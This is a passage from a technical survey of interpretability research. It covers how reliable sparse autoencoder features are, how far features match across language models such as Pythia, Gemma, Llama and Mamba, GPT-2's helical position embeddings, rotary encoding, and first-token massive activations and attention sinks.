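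Neither the SAE features nor the probe was reliable on other kinds of question. Some features matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, and several did well on equations with a missing variable. A few could tell whether the model would know a celebrity's age, on which the probe did badly, but on yes-or-no questions the features did badly too. Combining several features improved the score on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues found good features for those datasets when they searched on them directly, so the SAE contained useful features, but a search on one dataset often missed those that worked on another. They also tried SAEs for Llama 3 and found no answerability features.

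Google DeepMind, which had invested more in SAEs than almost anyone, reached a similar view of their practical value. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE features did, particularly on prompts unlike the training examples. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that DeepMind's interpretability team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team still released the Gemma Scope 2 suite, mainly for studying how models carry out multi-step behaviour, and the accompanying paper lists finding tasks on which SAEs beat simple baselines as an open problem.

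Steering with SAE features has had mixed results. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that slipped into Chinese while answering in English, and stopped when the team suppressed one Chinese-language feature. Qian and Scherrer had less success with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Copying in the whole activation vector at the end of a prompt, or an average of such vectors, switched 76 to 97 percent of outputs to English. Adding and removing hand-checked language features left the share at 0 to 5 percent, about the same as with no intervention. Poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain the failure, because these were the SAEs that scored above 0.90. The features also failed to switch the language in Qwen3.5-9B, and the Llama reconstructions were too poor to run the test. Copying whole vectors worked in all three models. The two papers' results are compatible, because suppressing a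 feature throughout an answer is a different intervention from adding features at a single token.

More fundamentally, it is unclear how much a good score shows about what an SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. In one version the decoder stays frozen, so every feature has a random direction and only the encoder learns when to activate it. These versions were modestly worse when measured by how well the language model predicts text from their reconstructions. When a classifier could use five features, they trailed the fully trained SAEs by 3 to 8 percent. Another version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points, matched or sometimes beat ordinary ReLU SAEs at preserving the model's predictions.

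Researchers could have run this comparison on GPT-2 small in 2023, since it doesn't require a newer model. A large set of directions with a trained encoder can apparently do quite well on reconstruction and classification tests even if the directions are meaningless. Before treating the features of a high-scoring Llama or Gemma SAE as parts of how the model works, researchers therefore need to compare its score with that of a partly random SAE on the same model.

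## Whether different models contain the same sparse autoencoder features

SAEs trained on different language models share many features, especially simple ones such as features for single words. It is hard to say how many, because even two SAEs trained on the same model find partly different features. Comparing features across models tests universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features or mechanisms. Most of these comparisons leave out GPT-2 because the usual way of matching features requires two models that split text into the same tokens.

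### How researchers match features

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and record how active every feature is on every token. They then calculate the correlation between each feature of the first SAE and each feature of the second, and pair each feature with the one it correlates with most strongly.

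Suppose two tiny SAEs, for models A and B, have three features each, with these activations on four words:

| | Monday | Friday | France | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A1 has a correlation of 0.90 with B2 and −0.52 with each of the others, so its match is B2. A2 matches B3 and A3 matches B1, both with a correlation of 1. B3 is twice as active as A2, but correlation doesn't depend on scale.

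The next step is to compare the geometry of the paired features. Each feature has a direction in its own model's residual stream, and the two streams may differ in width. Suppose A's stream has two dimensions, with A1 = (1, 0), A2 = (0.8, 0.6) and A3 = (0, 1), and B's has three, with their respective partners B2 = (0, 0, 1), B3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and B1 = (0, 1, 0). We can't compare the vectors number by number, but we can compare the distances between features within each model. A1 is 0.63 from A2 and 1.41 from A3, and A2 is 0.89 from A3. The distances between their partners in B are the same, so the two sets of distances have a rank correlation of 1. Pairing the features by number instead (A1 with B1, and so on) would give a rank correlation of −0.5.

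This comparison of distances is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A second measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds combinations of those dimensions that correlate across the paired features, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because two sets can score highly even if one is a stretched version of the other.

### Similar arrangements in Pythia, Gemma and Llama

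Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* on four main pairs of models: Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m; Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B; Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B; and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The appendix lists eight comparisons in all, some of them between base models and their tuned versions, but none involves GPT-2. The two models in a pair must share a tokenizer, because the method correlates activations token by token. GPT-2 uses a different tokenizer from Gemma and Llama, so this method can't compare it with either.

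Features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the team paired the same features at random. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. Middle layers matched best in both the Pythia and the Gemma pairs, while the first layer never scored significantly above random pairing. The team could test the Llama pair only at layer 25, where its SVCCA score was 0.3.

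These scores cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs whose most activating tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose two features shared no word among their top five tokens. They also dropped cases in which several features had the same best match. This usually left about 20 percent of the pairs, and only 7 percent for Llama. They computed the correlations on only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in a thousand would appear at most about 30 times.

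The filters narrow the claim, because requiring a shared word favours features for particular words, and the directions for related words may well lie close together in any competent model. They don't make the result circular, since they depend on activations and tokens while the scores depend on directions. The random baseline shows that the correct pairing matters, but it doesn't measure what share of one model's features exist in the other. Lan and colleagues therefore claim only that parts of the two feature spaces are similar, and report that many other parts are not.

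Similarity was stronger within some groups of related features. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA and 32 for countries scored 0.72, while random pairings within these groups scored about 0.15. Between the two generations of Gemma, the country features scored 0.39 and random pairings scored 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

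As a control, the team tested whether any SAE trained on text would give similar features, whatever the model had learned. They gave Pythia-70m random weights everywhere except its embedding layer, trained SAEs on it and compared them with SAEs for the real model. The scores were very low, and only about 1 percent of pairs passed the filters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and even for SAEs trained this way on real models, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs passed.

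High similarity also doesn't mean that an SAE trained on one model will work on another. SAEs for the first-generation Gemma-2b and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.84 on SVCCA, the highest figure Lan's paper gives for two different models. Yet Kissane and colleagues found that, for this same pair, the base model's SAE stopped working when applied to the tuned model.

*Semantic Convergence* draws too strong a conclusion from a similar result. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B and found a peak SVCCA score of 0.73, compared with 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairings. RSA reached only 0.22. They suggest that researchers could develop tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. That can't work for an SAE or a steering direction, because the two models' residual streams differ in width.

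Earlier studies by Engels, Leask and others, cited by Lan and colleagues, found that SAE features for months are arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with December next to January. Researchers can look for the circle in each model separately, so the finding doesn't require the models to share a tokenizer or their SAEs to have matching features. However, months are a favourable case because their order is the same in every model's training text.

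### How far two SAEs of the same model agree

Before attributing a mismatch to differences between language models, we need to know how often features match between SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random seed.

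Since both SAEs were trained on the same model, Paulo and Belrose could compare feature directions without using activations. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent of their features.

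Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated its description as accurate. A feature can therefore be missing from one SAE for Llama even though another SAE for the same model contains it.

The type of SAE strongly affects how many features recur across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for GPT-2 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this at layer 7 of GPT-2, calling a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other training runs contained a close match and unstable if at most 5 percent did. With an L1 penalty, 81 percent of features were stable and 0.3 percent unstable. With TopK at similar sparsity, 52 percent were stable and 10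 percent unstable, though TopK reconstructed the activations better (explained variance of 0.89 against 0.83). Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 use an L1 penalty and Llama Scope's use TopK, so matching features between those two collections would mix the effect of SAE type with the effect of the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the same test on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features:

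| Model | Layer | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42% | 14% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

(The GPT-2 figures for layer 7 differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of runs.)

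Seed dependence, first documented in small models, thus exists in a newer one too, but it is milder there. Gemma's wider residual stream doesn't seem to explain this. An SAE with 65,536 features has 28 times as many features as Gemma-2-2B's stream has dimensions, closer to GPT-2's ratio of 21 in the table. At that size, 48 to 59 percent of Gemma's features were stable and about 2 percent unstable. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap in Llama 3 8B than in smaller models, so repeatability doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. The two papers used different criteria, though, and Paulo and Belrose trained their Llama SAEs on feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream.

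The unstable features also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even after adjusting for how often each kind was active. Many unstable features respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or groups of related words.

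Individual unstable features rarely recur from one run to the next, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. This can happen when a few dimensions hold many concepts. Any two non-parallel lines can serve as axes for a plane, and nothing in the SAE's training fixes which two it will find. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the plane but divided it into different features. If models represented the months as points on a circle, those points would also lie in a plane, so two SAEs could divide the circle into different features even if it were identical in both models.

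Testing whether features are repeatable can also reveal ones that only look meaningful. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of features was stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Too little training data lowers the match rate further. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used a test of shared features like Paulo and Belrose's. For Gemma-2-2B the shares were:

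| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a form of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number kept per token can vary. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction isn't evidence that the individual features have settled. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8 percent of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

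These results help explain why, in Lan's appendix, two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376, well below the 0.70 for SAEs from two different Gemma models. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and the Gemma SAEs on at least 4 billion. A low score between GPT-2 and a newer model could likewise come from one poorly trained SAE.

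Starting values can also inflate the agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, so two SAEs of equal size could agree partly because they started from the same numbers. This might have raised Lan's scores for Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version, whose SAEs have the same dimensions. It is less of a concern for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose residual streams have different widths.

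### Transformers and Mamba

The best evidence on whether architecture changes the features comes from Mamba, a model without attention. Its layers are all recurrent, similar to the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which is similar in size, has the same tokenizer and was trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

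Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They ran a million tokens through them and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the most strongly correlated feature anywhere in Mamba. To separate architecture from chance, they then repeated the search in a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed, and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia. The average best correlations were:

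| Where they looked for a match | What differs from the original | L1 SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new SAEs | SAE seed | 0.806 | 0.726 |
| Pythia with another seed | SAE and model training | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Mamba | SAE, model training and architecture | 0.681 | 0.643 |

A random SAE of the same size and sparsity gave an average below 0.2. With L1 SAEs, the largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.806, came with the language model unchanged. Training a new Pythia lowered the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by a further 0.044. These drops don't measure the effect of each change exactly, partly because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave twice as many candidates. But changing the architecture also caused the smallest drop with TopK SAEs.

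GPT-2 and Llama are more alike in design than Pythia and Mamba, since both use attention throughout. Rotary embeddings, RMSNorm or gated layers alone are therefore unlikely to replace most of the features. This experiment held size and training data nearly constant, so differences in those could still do so. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern for 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba, which is some evidence that the result isn't limited to very small models.

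Matched features were also at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The same search among individual neurons gave an average correlation of only 0.291, so comparing neurons instead of SAE features would have missed most of the similarity.

Correlation favors simple features over abstract ones, which biases all these comparisons. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Abstract features scored lower even when they seemed to mean the same thing. For example, two features for words expressing a state of being, such as "was" and "isn't", had a correlation of only 0.295 because each was most active on different examples. The average correlation may therefore understate how many abstract concepts the models share, and it will fall if one model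 has more abstract features.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) later reported even closer agreement. It found no systematic difference between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, with 99.98 percent of Mamba's features near the top of an overlap scale. In the other studies, even two SAEs trained on the same model agree much less than this, so the scale may not distinguish close matches from loose ones.

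### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one set of SAE features for several models together, instead of training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four base models of roughly a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. These models have different tokenizers, so the method first aligns their tokens.

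Suppose one tokenizer splits "snowfall" into "snow" and "fall", and another splits it into "snowf" and "all". The aligner starts a window with the first token from each, "snow" and "snowf". It adds the next token to whichever text is shorter, and closes the window when the two texts match, here at "snowfall". It then takes each model's residual-stream vector at the last token of the window, where both models have processed the whole word. The same procedure works for four models and could in principle include GPT-2.

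Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which turns its vector $x_m$ into activations for one common list of features. Leaving out the bias terms, these are:

$$a_m = \text{ReLU}\big(W^m_{\text{enc}}\,x_m\big)$$

SharedSAE then selects a single set $I$ of active features for all the models:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert a_m\rVert$ stops a model with large activations from dominating the selection. About half the time, the selection is based on only one randomly chosen model, so the trained SAE also works when a user runs a single model. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's vector from the selected entries of $a_m$, at their original sizes.

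Training rewards using each model's activations to reconstruct its own vector and, after rescaling, the vectors of the other three models. Having to reconstruct the other models' vectors pushes feature 500 to represent the same thing in all four models, although it has a separate direction in each model's decoder.

The shared SAE explained an average of 80.3 percent of the variance when it selected features using only one model's activations at a time, compared with 83.1 percent for SAEs trained on one model each. A shared feature's activations in different models were 1.8 times as correlated as those of features matched between separate SAEs after training. Of the 128 most active features in each model for the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four models.

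Training produces much of this agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly encourages what two of their three tests measure, which is whether the models select the same features and whether the activations correlate. The third test, whether a feature has the same meaning in each model, is more independent of training. Descriptions that were clear for at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four, but only 17 percent of the descriptions qualified for this test. Scores for how a feature affects each model's output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models, so a feature for the same concept may affect two models' outputs differently.

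A harder test is to add new models to the finished dictionary. Ognev and colleagues fixed the existing features and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. In the main test, they left out each of the four original models in turn, built the dictionary from the other three, and then added the missing one. The dictionary explained about 97 to 98 percent as much of the added model's variance as that model's dedicated SAE did. The figure was also 97 percent for Qwen3.5-2B, despite its recurrent layers. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, the dictionary explained slightly more variance than the dedicated SAE.

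The original features were already fixed, so the new model could not have shaped them. But its encoder learned to select the same features as the other models, so training encouraged part of the agreement. The good reconstruction is more informative because it shows that features learned from other models can describe most of the variation in the new one. An SAE trained only on the new model might still have found different features. If a model with random weights could be reconstructed equally well from the same dictionary, the result would be weak evidence of what trained models have in common.

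### Looking for differences instead

A crosscoder also trains one list of features on several models, but researchers mostly use it to find differences between them. Each model has its own decoder, and a feature whose decoder vector is large in one model and close to zero in the other may be specific to the first. Crosscoders are a standard way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. As Ognev and colleagues describe, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended them to models from different families and introduced the two-model version of the alignment procedure above.

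Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder designed to find differences between models may also create them, by splitting one shared concept into two model-specific features when each model is most active on different examples of it. They had a similar problem in their own work and could not identify a single feature that was clearly specific to Mamba or Pythia.

In Ognev and colleagues' results, the extent to which models appeared to share features depended on the method. On the same four models, SharedSAE produced features that most models used about equally, while earlier shared-dictionary methods produced many that were nearly absent from at least one model. An ordinary crosscoder explained 68 to 69 percent of the variance in three of the models but only 23 percent in Gemma-3, so a feature that seemed to be missing from Gemma-3 might be one the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct.

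## Position features and first-token outliers

Llama, Gemma and Qwen don't have learned position vectors like GPT-2's, so findings about those vectors apply only to GPT-2 and models built like it. Newer models can still compute roughly where a token is, but researchers have so far found only weak traces of absolute position after the first few tokens. Findings about the first token have carried over better. In GPT-2 and the newer models that researchers have examined, the first token has a few enormous activations and receives a large share of the attention. The cause differs because in GPT-2 the effect starts from the first position vector, which the newer models lack.

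### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

In the LessWrong post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia found that three directions account for about 90 percent of the variation among GPT-2 small's 1,024 position vectors, which have 768 dimensions each. When plotted along those three directions, the positions form a helix, and only the first and last lie well off the curve.

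A helix would suit a model that often needs to look back a fixed number of tokens. Suppose position $i$ has the vector $p_i = (r\cos\omega i,\; r\sin\omega i,\; ci)$. Moving $N$ places along the helix is then the same rotation and shift wherever you start, so one fixed matrix could serve every position. The match between two positions is

$$p_i\cdot p_j = r^2\cos(\omega(i-j)) + c^2\,ij$$

and its first term depends only on the distance between them. A straight line would also allow fixed shifts, but commenters on the post suggested that LayerNorm favours a curled shape because it removes differences in length. Yedidia leaves the reason for the helix open.

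The shape varies even among models with GPT-2's design. Yedidia compared OpenAI's four GPT-2 models with five trained by Stanford and found a clear helix in all of them except GPT-2 XL, the largest. Stanford's helices had more loops, and three dimensions explained less of their variation. The first 100 positions were also more spread out in OpenAI's models than in Stanford's.

The token embeddings lie mostly outside the helix's three dimensions, which helps to keep a word's identity separate from its position. LayerNorm divides the sum of the two vectors by its length, but this does little to mix identity with position, as Gibson (2025) shows in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*. Token and position vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so the length of their sum is about $\sqrt{|e|^2+|p_i|^2}$, where $e$ is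 the token embedding and $p_i$ is the position vector. After the first 100 positions, $|p_i|$ changes only moderately, so LayerNorm scales a given word by about the same amount wherever it occurs in that range.

### Features, neurons and heads that respond to position

The first SAE in Bloom's GPT-2 set takes as input the sum of the token and position vectors, before any layer has changed it. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* used this to calculate every feature's response to every combination of token and position. About 50 of the 24,576 features responded to position, and almost none of these also responded to the token. The first few positions each had at least one feature of their own, while features for later positions covered a range of neighbouring positions.

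Bloom trained this SAE on texts of 128 tokens, so its training data didn't include the other 896 position vectors. On longer texts, its reconstructions are worse than random vectors of similar length. Features for words also fail. For example, one that responds to arrows such as "->" also activates on the fragment "leep" late in a text. According to the post, SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embedding, don't seem to have this problem. Bloom's SAE for GPT-2 is therefore best used on short texts, but the same limit may not apply to SAEs for Llama or Gemma.

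Gurnee and colleagues found feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 whose activations rise and fall with position roughly like a sine wave. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar neurons in a set of models that also encode absolute position. These oscillating neurons were the most common kind of position neuron in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and together they covered the whole range of positions. Larger models encoded absolute position less precisely, despite using the same type of encoding. Position neurons might therefore have weakened as models grew, even if developers had kept GPT-2's design.

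GPT-2 often uses its absolute position vectors to measure distance. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates the keys of first-layer heads in GPT-2 small into a token part and a position part. Each attention weight is then roughly proportional to a position preference multiplied by a token preference. For the six heads studied, this approximation typically moved only 5 percent of the attention to different tokens. The position preference for a given distance hardly changed from one place in the text to another. Some heads favoured nearby tokens, some spread their attention evenly, and some had a preference for recent tokens that faded slowly with distance.

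Gibson combined six of the slowly fading heads into a summary of the preceding text and used it to find neurons that respond to context, such as one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method would need changes in a rotary model, where position enters attention by rotating the content vectors and the keys therefore have no separate position part to subtract.

### Rotary embedding in two dimensions

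To see why rotary embedding makes attention depend on distance, take a query $q$ and a key $k$ with two numbers each, and think of them as arrows in a plane, at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their dot product is $|q||k|\cos(\alpha-\beta)$. Rotary embedding turns the query at position $m$ by $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$, which gives

$$|q||k|\cos\big((\alpha+m\theta)-(\beta+n\theta)\big)=|q||k|\cos\big(\alpha-\beta+(m-n)\theta\big)$$

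The two positions now appear only as the difference $m-n$. Suppose $\theta$ is 30°, the query starts at 0°, the key starts at 60°, and both have length one. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, both arrows point to 150° and their product is 1. At positions 105 and 103, both have turned 3,000° further, so the product is still 1. If the key is three places back instead, the product falls to $\cos 30° = 0.87$. This pair of numbers therefore gives its highest product when the key is two places back, wherever the two tokens are in the text.

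Real heads have many such pairs, each turning at its own speed, and add up their products. Llama 3 8B has 64 pairs per head, and pair $i$ turns by $\theta_i = 500{,}000^{-2i/128}$ radians per token, for $i = 0$ to 63. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists 500,000 as the base for all sizes of Llama 3. The fastest pair turns 57° per token, while the slowest needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. Fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow ones change little over a whole document.

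### How newer models can still detect absolute position

The derivation takes $q$ and $k$ as given, but a model calculates them from the residual stream, where earlier attention layers can add information about position. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to all of these, and the text begins with a special start marker whose value vector is $v$. The tenth token receives $v/10$ from the marker and the hundredth receives $v/100$, so a later layer can estimate a token's position from how much of $v$ is present.

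Position information can arise even without positional encodings. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, 2025) found that nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones, in both trained and untrained models. A model could use these similarities to reconstruct token order.

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested directly whether attention scores depend on absolute position in Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They predicted each head's scores from the distance between tokens, fitting a separate value for each distance, then added the two tokens' absolute positions and measured how much more of the variation the prediction explained. The average gain was 1 to 2 percentage points per head, but it was 25 to 31 points for queries among the first five tokens.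 After the first 25 tokens, it was below 2 points.

Removing the restriction of attention to earlier tokens reduced the average gain to 35 percent of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 12 percent in Mistral and 9 percent in Qwen. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the remainder to position information in the residual stream. In Llama, replacing the start marker's embedding removed 40 percent of this remainder for the earliest queries. The split between the effects of the restriction and the residual stream is only approximate, because the models were not trained without the restriction, and removing it also changes the residual stream.

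No structure as compact as GPT-2's helix was found in Llama. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the single direction that best predicted position reduced the effect of absolute position by only 3 percent, while disabling 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17 percent. These tests concern attention scores, so they do not show whether Llama or Qwen has individual SAE features or neurons for absolute position. The tests did not include Gemma.

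### The size of first-token outliers

Some activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. Each is a single number in a token's vector, and they occur in the same few dimensions whatever the text.

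| Model | Largest activation | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | first token, punctuation, some words such as "and" |

In GPT-2, as in Llama-2-13B, only the first token has outlier activations. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel had already found activations of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's late layers. The finding therefore carried over to newer models, but a researcher who checks only the first token in those models may miss outliers at other tokens.

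Massive activations behave like constants that the model depends on. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference. Tuning models to follow instructions also left most of the activations' values and locations unchanged.

Large activations make the whole vector long. Ruscio and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector in Llama-3.2-3B grew from about 1 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the length of a typical later token's vector at the same depth. The ratio was similar in Mistral. The first token's vector was identical in every prompt that began with the start marker, because the first token can attend only to itself.

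An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but carries little information, and it is usually the token with the massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes much longer around layer 2, and the attention it receives jumps there too (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vectors are short but point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so they still produce high attention scores. Its value vectors are also short, so a head that puts most of its attention on that token adds little to the residual stream.

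### What triggers the sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's strong attention to the first token back to the first position vector. GPT-2's first feed-forward block turns this vector into very large values in three dimensions of the residual stream. Each attention head in later layers adds a learned constant, called the query bias, to every query. The bias adds $b_Q\cdot k_j$ to the score for token $j$, whichever token is attending. In most heads, the bias points in a similar direction to the key that the three large values produce, so almost every token attends strongly to the first.

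They tested this explanation by changing parts of GPT-2 small as it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each. The figures below show the average share of attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
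| Remove the query bias in every layer | 0.251 |
| Stop keys from reading the three large dimensions | 0.367 |
| Stop keys from reading three random dimensions | 0.563 |

Position causes the sink in GPT-2, and the word at that position hardly matters. Removing the query bias or the three dimensions still leaves some attention on the first token, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

Llama has neither position vectors nor query biases, so it must produce its sink another way. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks. The first token attends only to itself, so attention moves its vector towards the same direction $s$ in every prompt. The gated feed-forward layer multiplies two values computed from its input, and both respond to $s$.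 For an input $h$, the output in the affected dimensions is therefore roughly $\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$, where $\lambda$ is very large. This turns an ordinary vector into an outlier within one layer.

In all seven models tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary tokens became outliers when placed first in a text, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can become outliers later in a text because early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token must.

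Ruscio and colleagues argue instead that newer models tie the sink to the start marker. When they moved the marker to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, the head most focused on that position gave it 92 percent of its attention. When they removed the marker and put an uncommon word first, the first position received less than 5 percent. But position seems to matter too, because after they moved the marker, the head most focused on the first position still gave it 59 percent. The Qwen model they tested uses no start marker and had a strong sink on whichever token came first. The two papers measured different things in mostly different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

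The details of the newer mechanism are also unsettled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that massive activations appear when a single dimension of the feed-forward block's input passes a threshold. It reports that a premise of another 2026 explanation holds in only a few models.

### How one token can dominate an SAE's error

Suppose a text has 128 tokens. The first has an activation vector of length 30, and the others have length 1. The squared lengths are 900 for the first token and 127 for all the others together. If the SAE makes the same relative error on every token, the first token accounts for $900/1027$, or 88 percent, of the total squared error. With the length ratio of 14 measured in Llama-3.2-3B, the share would be 61 percent.

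An SAE could then score well while learning almost nothing about the text. If it reconstructed the first token perfectly and returned zeros for the other 127, its explained variance would be about 0.88 (assuming the ordinary vectors average to zero). One feature would be enough, because the first token's vector is nearly constant.

The outlier also distorts the scaling of activations before training. Scaling the vectors to a mean squared length of one would mean dividing them all by $\sqrt{1027/128}=2.8$. Ordinary vectors would shrink to a length of 0.35, and an L1 penalty would weigh on them 2.8 times as heavily as it would without the outlier.

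Newer SAEs avoid these problems because their training data leaves out such tokens. Leaving out only the first position would not be enough for Llama-2-7B, where the first full stop or line break can also be an outlier. A limit on vector length would exclude both kinds of outlier.

Users of these SAEs need to leave out the same tokens, because one very poor reconstruction could otherwise dominate the reported error of an SAE that works well on ordinary text. The risk is greater in experiments that replace the model's activations with reconstructions, since removing four massive activations can ruin a model's predictions. Keeping the first token's original vector avoids that damage.

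### Designs that weaken or replace sinks

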